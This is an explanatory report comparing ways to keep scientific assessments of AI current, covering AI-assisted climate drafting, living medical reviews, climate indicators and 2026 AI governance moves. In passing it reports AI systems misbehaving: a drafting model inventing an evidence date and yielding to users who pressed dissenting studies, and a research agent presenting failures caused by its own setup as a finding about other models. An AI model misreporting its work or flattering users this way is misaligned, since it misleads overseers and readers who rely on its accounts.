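WHO's influenza experts start from data that laboratories have already prepared, but people who write scientific assessments usually have to find, read and weigh the studies themselves. Climate scientists have tried giving part of that work to an AI system. Other researchers, in medicine and climate science, update existing findings so that nobody has to wait for a full new edition.

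### Thirteen scientists and a drafting system

The most direct trial took place over five weeks in November and December 2025. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists used a system built on Google's Gemini models to assess the stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat through the Atlantic. They deliberately chose a difficult topic. Measurements, traces of past climates and computer models give conflicting evidence about the circulation, and no experiment can settle the matter. The group had plenty of experience leading IPCC and similar reports, but only a minority had published on the circulation.

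Gemini first wrote an outline for the scientists to edit. It then expanded their version into a full draft, picking sources from about 1,660 papers that the team had collected. The scientists revised the six sections in small groups. Finally, the system merged the sections, and four scientists went through the whole report.

| Phase | Words before and after revision | References before and after | Scientists | Versions | Recorded time |
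|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 798 → 2,107 | None | 8 | 16 | 5 h 17 min |
| Six sections | 3,475 → 8,269 | 26 → 79 | 13 | 78 | 33 h 48 min |
| Full report | 7,787 → 7,918 | 79 → 67 | 4 | 10 | 7 h 28 min |

The scientists were logged in to the system for a total of 46 hours 33 minutes, an average of about three and a half hours each. Login time is only a rough measure of how long they worked, and it leaves out anything they did elsewhere, such as proofreading offline.

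Most participants who gave an estimate thought the same job would take 100 to 200 person-hours without AI, two to four times as long as with it. In a later survey, seven of the 13 said the system made them two to three times faster, and four said more than ten times. These are guesses, since no second group wrote the report without AI. The time needed without AI also depends on who writes the report. One participant thought a specialist might need 150 hours and a climate scientist from another field 300.

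### What survived revision

Buck and colleagues compared the first full draft with the final report, sentence by sentence, using two measures:

$\text{Retention} = \dfrac{\text{draft sentences with a match in the final report}}{\text{all draft sentences}} = \dfrac{123}{131} = 93.9\%$

$\text{Intervention} = 1 - \dfrac{\text{final sentences with a match in the draft}}{\text{all final sentences}} = 1 - \dfrac{120}{288} = 58.3\%$

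The final report kept nearly all of the draft's themes, but the scientists added more than half of its content. Gemini did the matching, and one of the paper's authors checked every pair by hand.

The retention figure can overstate how much of the draft's meaning survived, because a match requires only the same theme. Gemini's draft described a scientific consensus that the circulation was weakening, with human activity as a significant cause. The scientists changed this to say that several lines of evidence suggest the circulation "may have weakened" since the mid-20th century. The paper gives these as an example of a draft sentence and its final version, so the measure apparently counts a claim as retained even when experts have contradicted it.

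Buck and colleagues consider this one of the two most consequential corrections. In the other, the scientists lowered the confidence rating from medium to low for the claim that human activity had weakened the circulation. The system had missed measurements suggesting that the circulation was more stable than people had thought, and it tended to smooth over conflicting evidence to produce a single consistent account.

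Gemini also described the draft as covering knowledge "as of late 2023, early 2024", a period it had made up. The scientists replaced this with the date of the newest evidence in the report. This mistake would do more damage in an assessment of AI, where readers need the evidence cut-off to judge how much capabilities have changed since.

Eight of the 13 scientists also noticed the system being too agreeable. When a user pressed it to take account of a dissenting study, it sometimes gave that study far more space than the rest of the evidence justified. In any international body, an author with a favourite paper or a government with a favourite conclusion could exploit this weakness quite easily unless colleagues were watching.

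The same 13 scientists, who also co-wrote the paper, judged the report's quality. Eight called it a solid foundation that needed minor polish, three were neutral, and two thought it needed a significant overhaul. None thought it was ready for peer review. Four did not trust the system at all to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence, and none trusted it completely.

Buck and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a single trial with one topic, one group and no control. They also switched to a newer Gemini model after the outline, which makes the time savings harder to interpret. Some of the team work at Google DeepMind, whose model they were testing. No government took part, so the trial did not test government approval. But even the newer model is now a year old, and its successors may well make fewer of these mistakes.

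### Hours saved and weeks saved

The project took five weeks, although 46 hours is little more than one person's working week. The scientists presumably had other work, and one remarked that the AI answered almost at once, while it was unclear when a co-author would reply. Halving the hours in a project like this would not halve the production lag.

If AI cut two weeks from the three-month lag in a yearly report, the average age of the evidence would fall from nine months to eight and a half. At METR's faster rate, capabilities on an average day would be 5.1 times what the report described, instead of 5.7 times. Authors would gain more by using the saved hours to write a second edition each year, if the reviewers could keep up.

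### Living reviews that stop living

Medical researchers have more experience with frequent updates. A systematic review uses a set method to gather all the studies on a question and assess them together. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, a research protocol, defines a living review as one that is "continually updated, incorporating relevant new evidence as it becomes available." Living reviews suited the pandemic, when studies appeared very quickly. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) counted 97 living reviews on covid-19 by November 2022.

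Many living systematic reviews of COVID-19 research, which are meant to be updated as new evidence appears, did not stay current. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* examined the 25 published by Cochrane, an international network known for its medical reviews. Thirteen were never updated, eight were updated once, and only four were updated more than once. Nine of the 25 first appeared in 2022 or 2023, so some had not had much time. Even so, 20 of the 25 were labelled as living in June 2023, including several that had never been updated.

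The pattern also appears outside covid research and Cochrane. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* describes a survey of 76 living reviews with a median of two versions each, the original and one update. The average was 3.7, so a few teams updated far more often than the rest. Among reviews with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, which for a six-month schedule means more than a year and a half. None of the 76 carried a notice that its authors had retired it.

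Teams can have good reasons to stop updating a review, such as when the question is settled, but the more common reasons seem to be workload and money. In a pilot, teams had to screen 3 to 300 new records a month, and authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on the work. They also struggled with the publication process and lacked the resources to continue for years. These reviews generally address narrow questions, such as whether a treatment works. An AI assessment covers dozens of questions, and its authors would need to keep up with all of them.

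Some teams update their reviews both on a schedule and after important events. *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*, the plan for a living review of new drugs, schedules a search every six months and allows extra ones after a major regulatory approval or an important trial, so the team doesn't have to wait months to include a decisive result. But two people must still screen the new studies independently, and the team must reassess the risk of bias and the certainty of the evidence. AI could probably do much of the searching and first screening, which would remove one reason living reviews lapse.

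### Yearly numbers between IPCC reports

Climate scientists have had more success with a narrower kind of update. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) is the fourth in a yearly series that updates key figures from the IPCC's sixth assessment, such as greenhouse gas concentrations, the heat building up in the Earth system and human-caused warming. Human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025, according to a notice from the journal, Earth System Science Data.

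Science Media Centre's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 25* explains that the scientists follow the methods of the IPCC's physical-science volume as closely as possible. They therefore don't have to reargue how to measure warming each time. They publish in a journal and don't need governments to approve a summary line by line, so the deadlock over the seventh assessment has not stopped them.

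The series is not especially quick. Most of the data in the 2026 edition ran to the end of 2025, and the paper came out on 11 June, more than five months later. The greenhouse gas emissions data stopped at 2024, as the data release for *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* shows. With a year between editions, the main figures are about 11 months old on average. Forster and colleagues expect warming to pass 1.5°C in about four years, which implies a rise of roughly 0.03°C a year, so an 11-month-old figure is out by about 0.03°C. That hardly matters to a negotiator, but an AI capability figure of the same age would be far less useful.

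The series also takes many people to produce. More than 70 scientists from 17 countries contributed to the latest edition, according to EU Reporter, about twice as many people as wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service now contracts for its production, which should make the series more secure than a review that depends on volunteers. But according to the abstract of *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, political and funding decisions threaten some of the ocean and satellite measurements the series relies on.

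An equivalent for AI would need measurements that stay comparable for years. Scientists can measure temperature in much the same way in 2026 as in 2021, but METR had to replace its tasks because they had become too easy for newer models. Anyone producing yearly AI indicators would have to run old and new tests side by side for a while, so that readers could tell whether scores changed because the models improved or because the test was different. The climate series updates quantities but doesn't settle disputes, such as whether the Atlantic circulation is close to collapse. Settling those takes the kind of judgement that the 13 scientists had to supply themselves.

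### Can AI supply the judgement?

In the November results from Epoch AI, Hong found that newer models doing research tasks still struggled to pick out the key findings, tended to rely on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a problem for any plan to have an AI model check its own draft or another model's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of such a failure from an October round of the same tests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models under test could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, though its own setup had caused them. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have missed the error. Claude Fable 5.1, however, made basic charts well enough that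 Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it.

Judging which research is worth doing is closer to what an assessment panel does. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. They used the scores to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, while the others were close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would have agreed with the original experts' choices 77% of the time.

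Some models changed their preferences considerably when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This fault is probably correctable, since removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

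In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, readers objected that the humans could talk to each other while the models could not, and that neither had enough time. One reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One of the test's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. The 60% is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, because there were only 92 pairs.

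The experts' disagreement may be the more useful result. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues found agreement clearly above chance only for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence, where it reached 68%. The 77% figure comes from narrowing these further to pairs with a large gap in scores. On most of the proposals, then, there was no expert consensus for a model to match. A panel that replaced its discussions with an AI summary might save weeks but lose the step that makes its agreement meaningful.

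AI does better when its answers can be checked. *TasteVal* (2026) compared models with human experts at designing and interpreting experiments with measurable results, and the best model beat the expert baseline. Some assessment work is similar, such as recalculating a growth rate or checking whether a cited paper contains the number attributed to it. Deciding how much confidence to place in thin and conflicting evidence is different, because later measurements may never show who was right.

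### Where the time would come from

Buck and colleagues asked the 13 scientists which tasks AI had sped up most. Eight chose drafting and summarising, seven chose finding and screening literature, three chose structuring, and none chose harmonising the tone among co-authors. Living reviews and the climate indicators instead save time by reusing a settled method and replacing only the evidence that has changed.

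Review could take longer than before. Participants said that every statement in an IPCC report written with such a system would have to be traceable to its source, and one wanted a human expert to approve each sentence. Several would also have preferred a small core team to write the draft and a separate team to criticise it. Separating the teams is sensible, but it would bring back some of the delay that a single group avoids.

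AI would probably save the IPCC only a limited amount of time. Author selection, drafting and revision took 38 of the 70 months before approval of its last physical-science volume. Even if AI had halved all of that, including author selection, the volume would still have taken 51 months. AI would not shorten the review periods or the governments' negotiations. The International AI Safety Report could benefit more because it does not need government approval, so work that AI can speed up accounts for a larger share of its lag.

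## What governments did with the assessments

A current, accurate report can still have no effect on policy. Around 2000, researchers including David Cash, William Clark and Ronald Mitchell studied why some environmental assessments influenced policy and others did not. They concluded that an influential assessment usually combines three qualities. It is relevant, because it answers a question decision-makers actually face, in time for them to use it. It is credible, because readers trust the evidence and reasoning. It is also legitimate, because readers think it was produced fairly and took account of views and interests like theirs.

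Each quality depends on the audience, so one government may find a report legitimate while another dismisses it. The three can also conflict. Recruiting authors from more countries may make a report more legitimate, but it takes time, so the report may come too late for the decision it was meant to inform. Publishing faster mainly improves relevance, and it can damage the other two qualities if authors skip reviews or consultations.

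An assessment's influence can depend heavily on its timing. American federal scientists spent ten years and about half a billion dollars studying acid rain, but delivered their final assessment too late to have much influence on the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.

Cash and colleagues also found that influence tended to come more from long exchanges between experts and officials than from the finished document. This is a fair argument for slow bodies, because officials who have argued over a summary for two weeks know what is in it, while those who receive a new AI report by email every few months probably do not.

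### The IPCC's influence

The best-known claim for the IPCC's influence concerns the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. According to Carbon Brief, the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, is credited with informing that goal. It can't have settled the 1.5°C figure by itself, because small island states had campaigned for that limit for years, and the governments that adopted it in Paris had to ask the IPCC for a special report on it. The assessment gave negotiators a shared account of what more warming would do, and they chose the numbers by bargaining.

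The sixth assessment's part in the first global stocktake is easier to trace, because the Paris Agreement commits countries to considering the "best available science". Bill Hare of Climate Analytics calls the assessment a "critical element" of the stocktake, and thinks one of its most important contributions was the finding that cutting emissions is relatively cheap. The stocktake then informed the national climate goals for 2035, which were due in 2025. The assessment's influence on those goals is harder to see, since each government sets its own.

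Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that publishing the next reports before the 2028 summit would put countries under "much higher pressure" to agree on stronger messages. But Goldberg said an earlier date would not change the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind climate politics. Kari de Pryck likewise said that expertise would not "translate directly" into the stocktake.

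Interests surely decide most of the outcome, but governments would hardly have argued for almost three years over a publication date if they thought the reports had no effect. Some governments evidently expect a timely report to make certain positions harder to defend in public, which is a form of influence even if it falls well short of deciding policy.

Goldberg also thinks that 2028 is already late. Countries started collecting information for the second stocktake in November 2026, and some could later object that a very long report had arrived too close to the decision. An assessment is relevant only if it comes out early enough for officials to prepare positions on it. Five days' notice before the first UN Dialogue on AI was very short by that standard.

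### Where the AI reports turn up

The record for the AI assessments is much shorter and consists mostly of citations and borrowed terms. These show that somebody read a report, but not that a government would have acted differently without it, which is what influence on policy means.

Perhaps the best example is California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, which includes rules on reporting AI incidents in four categories of risk. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion from July 2026 in which participants traced those rules partly to the International AI Safety Report, and also to a report on frontier AI that California had commissioned. The California report probably mattered more, because it was written for the state's policymakers.

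Participants also noted that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects) appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking risks. But they disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously without evidence of human-level AI. A government can adopt the report's categories without adopting its priorities. The meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous, and the summary does not identify the Chinese provisions, so both examples are weaker evidence than a citation in the laws themselves.

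If the participants were right, though, lawmakers in two rival countries used the part of the report that goes out of date most slowly. A yearly edition was frequent enough for that, and one every three years might have been too.

The reports' influence is harder to see in summit texts. The UK had commissioned the International AI Safety Report, yet in February 2025, weeks after the first edition, both it and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. A UK government spokesperson complained that the text did not sufficiently address national security, which the report covered extensively.

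At their summit in June 2026, G7 leaders committed to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to AI systems suited to a user's age. Two weeks later, the United Nations published a report in which the scientific panel warned of the same harms and cited more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos from 2025. A reader who overlooked the dates could give the report too much credit for the G7's commitments.

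### The first Global Dialogue

The UN panel presented its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue in July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Speakers used the report. In a UN transcript, one cites its figure that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The panel had taken that figure from the UN's trade and development agency, so its influence here was useful but modest, in that it helped an existing number reach more people.

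The Dialogue's co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh opportunities against risks
- persistent divides in infrastructure, skills and computing power
- human rights, and especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a platform

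The first point includes a call to build "capacity, not access alone", which is very close to one of the panel's main findings. But governments had already ranked capacity-building first in pre-session consultations that began months before the panel published anything. The panel may have given them better arguments for something they already wanted.

None of the four points deals directly with dangerous capabilities or the control of AI agents, which the panel had treated at length. The speeches, whose recurring theme was access to the technology, had a similar gap. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, found that participants often called for coordination but said very little about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

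They also found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights explicitly. The co-chairs' third area of convergence therefore seems to overstate how much governments agreed. Summaries of this kind have to be acceptable to almost everyone, so they are poor evidence of what governments have agreed.

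Some participants in the July discussion thought the panel's report had extended the UN's debate beyond capacity-building into safety and security, although others found the talk abstract. If the report did broaden the debate, that would be a reasonable achievement for a panel less than a year old. However, no government appears to have announced a new policy because of the report.

The difference in priorities may be hard to resolve. In the consultations, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A report about the newest models can be highly relevant to the British and American governments but much less so to a ministry trying to obtain computing power. The Center on International Cooperation argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the UN's wide membership makes its process more legitimate but substantive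 agreement harder.

### Hacking ability in 2026

In 2026, governments had to respond much faster to the jump in AI's hacking ability. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. In April, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

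The UN panel's report explains why a developer might hold such a model back. Within a few weeks of testing, advanced models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely by sending two malformed data packets. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

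| 2026 | Developers and national authorities | International bodies |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | |
| May | US testing centre announces agreements with three more developers | G7's Hiroshima reporting framework gets an update |
| June | US president signs an order on early access to models; US restricts two Anthropic models | G7 leaders discuss sharing information on incidents |
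| July | | UN panel's report describes the Mythos episode; governments meet in Geneva |
| September | White House asks developers to hold models back from UK testers | UN panel publishes a brief on the Hugging Face break-in; OECD publishes a paper on agents |
| October | Washington drops its request | EU cites its first harmonised AI standard |
| December | UK institute reports that two OpenAI models beat its hardest test network | |

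The US government began with voluntary measures. In May its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licences. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not explain what the government should do with the model during those 30 days beyond deciding whether the order covers it. The order also gives the standards agency that houses the testing centre only a consultative role.

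Within two weeks the US Commerce Department had gone much further, putting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, and the company switched both off worldwide, according to *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026), an edition of a daily newsletter. The UK asked for an exemption for its nationals, but the White House called the idea "completely illogical". In late June the US government approved customers one at a time for a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also let about 100 vetted organisations use Mythos 5 again for defence, but published no criteria for choosing them.

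All of this, including the US government's main decisions, happened before the UN panel's report came out on 1 July. The panel described the April episode less than three months after it happened, which is quick for an international assessment. The earlier International AI Safety Report may have influenced American officials, but no public evidence shows that it did, and the United States had left the report's advisory panel before the 2026 edition.

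The dispute extended to the UK AI Security Institute in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

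Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten its hardest simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra had come out in November, so its result took only weeks to publish. GPT-6 Astra had been available since about the beginning of September, so governments that relied on published results waited three months for its result.

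### Incident reporting

Two days before the reversal, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Eighteen days earlier, the UN panel's September brief had reviewed incident reporting as a practice that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use. The timing may suggest a connection but doesn't establish one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was one of several possible influences. California already had reporting rules, G7 leaders had in June discussed sharing information about incidents, and the Hugging Face break-in had made the problem obvious. The brief might have added a little pressure, or none. A researcher would need drafts, internal correspondence or interviews with the officials involved to find out, and few of these become public within months.

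### What ISO, IEC and the OECD did

The OECD was active during these months but did not address hacking ability directly. In May the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD supports, was updated with more data sources. The framework's supporters also encouraged companies to use the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the texts from their June meeting. The OECD published its paper on agents on 24 September, the day the dispute over British testing became public.

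ISO and IEC's joint AI committee still had no project on dangerous capabilities. Even on ISO's shortest standard track, the committee's planned guidance on red teaming would not appear until around the end of 2027, about 20 months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

None of these organisations has a mandate to decide who may use a new model, so it would be unfair to say they failed to respond to an emergency. They could, however, have supplied an agreed way to describe and test hacking ability. British and American testers could then have compared results more easily, and the US government could have cited the standard when it chose which customers to approve. To help, the standard would have had to exist before April.

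Other organisations have started work on this problem. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a workshop on AI testing in July, and a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool tests and expertise from around the world. The difficulty will be agreeing on whose tests to accept, because two rival powers are involved.

### Speed and permission

National authorities were clearly faster than international bodies in 2026. They could act within days or weeks because they had technical staff, direct contact with developers and no need for other countries' agreement. The British institute could also run the models itself, which no change of schedule would let the UN panel do.

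But faster decisions were not necessarily better. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models with little warning, and some people abroad might have used those models for defence. Nobody outside the US government could check whether it had chosen the approved organisations sensibly. Several countries that signed an American declaration on technology supply chains now want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models, and some firms are turning to Chinese models. A consensus body would have been far too slow to make these decisions in June, but it might have written criteria for them in advance.

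The UK institute's position is also less secure than its technical record suggests, because developers let it test their models voluntarily. Any of them can stop, and the US government can ask them to. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was due to argue in a speech that Britain could not rely on the companies alone. The EU is in a stronger position on paper, because its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

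If the UK institute could no longer test the newest models, other countries would be affected too. It hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report and publishes results that other governments read. Without its tests, international assessments would have to rely more on companies' own figures. The UN panel already complains that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

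The UK institute and the UN panel have different strengths in relevance, credibility and legitimacy, so neither can easily replace the other. The institute has more recent results, which come from its own tests, while the panel depends on evidence from others. But the institute answers to one government, and developing countries have no formal say in what it studies. The panel has members from all five UN regions.

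Most countries have no comparable institute. The panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and it suggested building regional institutes or sending technical staff to work with regulators. Until they do, these countries depend on what foreign testers decide to publish.

That may be tolerable for hacking. A company network in Nairobi runs much of the same software as one in London, so a British result is a useful warning in both places. It is a bigger problem for other risks. The panel notes that safeguards may not fit local habits, and gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A testing team in London could easily miss such a scam, however quickly it worked.

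## Proposed schedules and mandates compared

Proposals for keeping up with AI differ mainly in who writes the text, who has to approve it and what triggers the next version. Some would only inform governments, while others would create shared norms or bind developers.

### Designs that inform governments

Under the UN's current design, the panel publishes a broad report each year and can issue thematic briefs at any time, so readers do not have to wait for the next annual report to learn about something important. The panel's members approve the text themselves by "broad consensus". In the preliminary report the UN published in July, they affirmed general agreement but did not have to endorse every point, so a single dissenter could not hold up publication.

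The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a busier schedule while governments were still negotiating the panel. Each working group would publish a report, an update six months later, and extra reports on timely topics. A group could release a preliminary draft as soon as its members approved it, then publish the final version after consulting the main expert committee. That committee would base the annual report on the groups' work. Governments kept the annual report and allowed working groups and briefs, but did not require anything every six months.

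In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued that no single body could do all the assessment needed. Including more countries slows the work, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest information, much of which companies hold. They therefore proposed two tracks. The UN would assess AI's risks and benefits broadly over a cycle of several years, with governments as closely involved as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. Officials would be more likely to accept the UN's findings because they would have helped to write them. The scientists' reports could include forecasts, which governments would probably fight over if they were closely involved.

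The UN did almost the reverse, with a yearly report that no government approves. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, works in a similar way. Governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve the reports. Pouget and colleagues thought that model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions about the technology's economic benefits. They feared that a scientist-led UN panel would dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still not win political acceptance. The discussion does not look diluted so far, since the panel's first brief was about losing control of AI. Acceptance is more doubtful because the United States voted against the panel, though it might have opposed a government-run panel just as strongly.

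The narrower yearly report exists too, as the International AI Safety Report, but it still lacks the permanent international host that Pouget and colleagues wanted. They found drawbacks in all three hosts they considered. The national AI institutes have technical knowledge, but few countries have one. The OECD is good at yearly technical reports but is unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, is more independent and inclusive, but often has to raise money project by project.

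National institutes could also publish their own joint reports. Oxford researchers recommend that institutes worldwide do so once or twice a year, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals. Because institutes run their own tests, they would not need to wait for published papers. However, an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to trust one another's results. China had no official national institute in early 2025, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

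Standing public indicators would replace much of the drafting with measurement. A technical team would run the same tests every month or quarter and publish the results, much as climate scientists publish yearly figures for warming. But test scores don't show how much harm an AI model could do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for institutions that can maintain and update models of the risk. One method the paper compares uses a Bayesian network, which links the steps leading to a harm and revises the estimates when new evidence arrives.

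Suppose an attacker must complete three steps, with chances of 50%, 20% and 80%, each assuming the previous step succeeded. The attack succeeds 8% of the time. If a new test shows that an AI model raises the chance at the middle step to 60%, the overall chance of success rises to 24%, and nobody has to re-estimate the other steps. But Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best way to build risk models like this, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. A monthly risk figure would probably look more precise than it was, so a team starting now would do better to publish test results.

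### Designs that set norms

NeurIPS, an annual AI research conference, drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that the conference help researchers reach agreed positions that policymakers can use. Bommasani thinks that the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence well, but that its team of over a hundred people already has enough to do without trying to settle researchers' disagreements.

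The proposal starts with cheap pilots. A standing working group would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference, which would also have a special track for surveys of scientists' views and analyses of conflicting evidence. Organizers would hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference to get some idea of whether the arguments had changed anyone's mind.

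NeurIPS could list the tests of AI models it considers trustworthy. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to use evaluation methods that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what those methods are. A list from NeurIPS would have no legal force, but regulators could adopt it, and the conference could revise it every year. The design is therefore better suited to setting norms than to providing general information.

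Bommasani expects the complaint that policy is not the job of a scientific conference, and replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy. Bommasani also expects the complaint that AI researchers disagree too much, and replies that people who disagree about AI's future can still agree on better ways to measure it. That is plausible for choosing tests but less so for setting thresholds. Bommasani describes some researchers who favour compute thresholds, some who reject them, and others who would use them only alongside different measures. Safety researchers also agreed little in the *TASTE* experiment, which suggests that the surveys would often find no consensus.

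The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a 2025 research conference, gives some idea of what such a process can produce. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers subjects including the control of highly capable systems and incident response. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, such as "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs. Principles like this should last for years, but someone still has to turn them into tests.

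Kristina Fort, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommends that national institutes write some standards themselves, because they could do so faster than ISO and IEC. But other countries might see those standards as less legitimate.

### Designs that bind

Most treaty proposals would regulate AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The lowest thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues found range from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train today would take about $3 \times 10^{23}$ in five years, and an unrevised threshold of $10^{25}$ would not cover it.

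Proposals therefore include ways to revise the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions could come as often as every couple of months, which would be very hard for a meeting of governments but feasible for a technical body.

Scholefield and colleagues would give that job to the national institutes. Under their "conditional" treaty, institutes would also test models during development, and governments would have to pause the work if an institute found an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the United States and China would both have to join. Of the designs compared here, it would give outsiders the strongest access to unreleased models, but it is the furthest from being agreed.

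A study that Scholefield and colleagues cite found that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. Robert Trager and others would apply this to AI by requiring certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Another option is a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Its supporters recommend listing the protocols and their deadlines at the start, because the convention could otherwise stay too vague to have any effect.

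A legislature can write a duty into law without waiting for a treaty, and put the technical threshold in an annex or clause that a regulator can revise with expert advice. The EU's AI Act set a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, which the EU's AI Office can help update. President Biden's 2023 executive order and a California bill, SB 1047, both used $10^{26}$ and delegated revisions. Delegation did not protect either measure from being blocked or undone. California's governor vetoed the bill, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

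### The designs side by side

The intervals in the table follow the proposals where they give one. Most of the production lags are estimates.

| Design | Update interval | Likely production lag | Who approves | Access to unreleased models | Binding force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN annual report with briefs | 12 months; briefs at any time | 2–4 months | Panel members | None by right | None | Depends on what companies disclose |
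| Two tracks | Several years (broad); 12 months (narrow) | About 12 months; 3 months | Governments; independent scientists | Only through companies or intermediaries | None | Two bodies to fund and coordinate |
| National institutes' reports | 6 or 12 months | 1–2 months | Institutes | Yes, where developers agree | None | Few countries take part |
| Conference consensus | 12 months | 2–3 months | Researchers | None by right | None, unless regulators adopt it | Ties to industry |
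| Public indicators | 1–3 months | Weeks | Technical team | Only if developers provide it | None | Tests become too easy |
| Trigger-based updates | No fixed interval | 1 month | Expert panel | Depends on the host | None | Gradual change sets nothing off |
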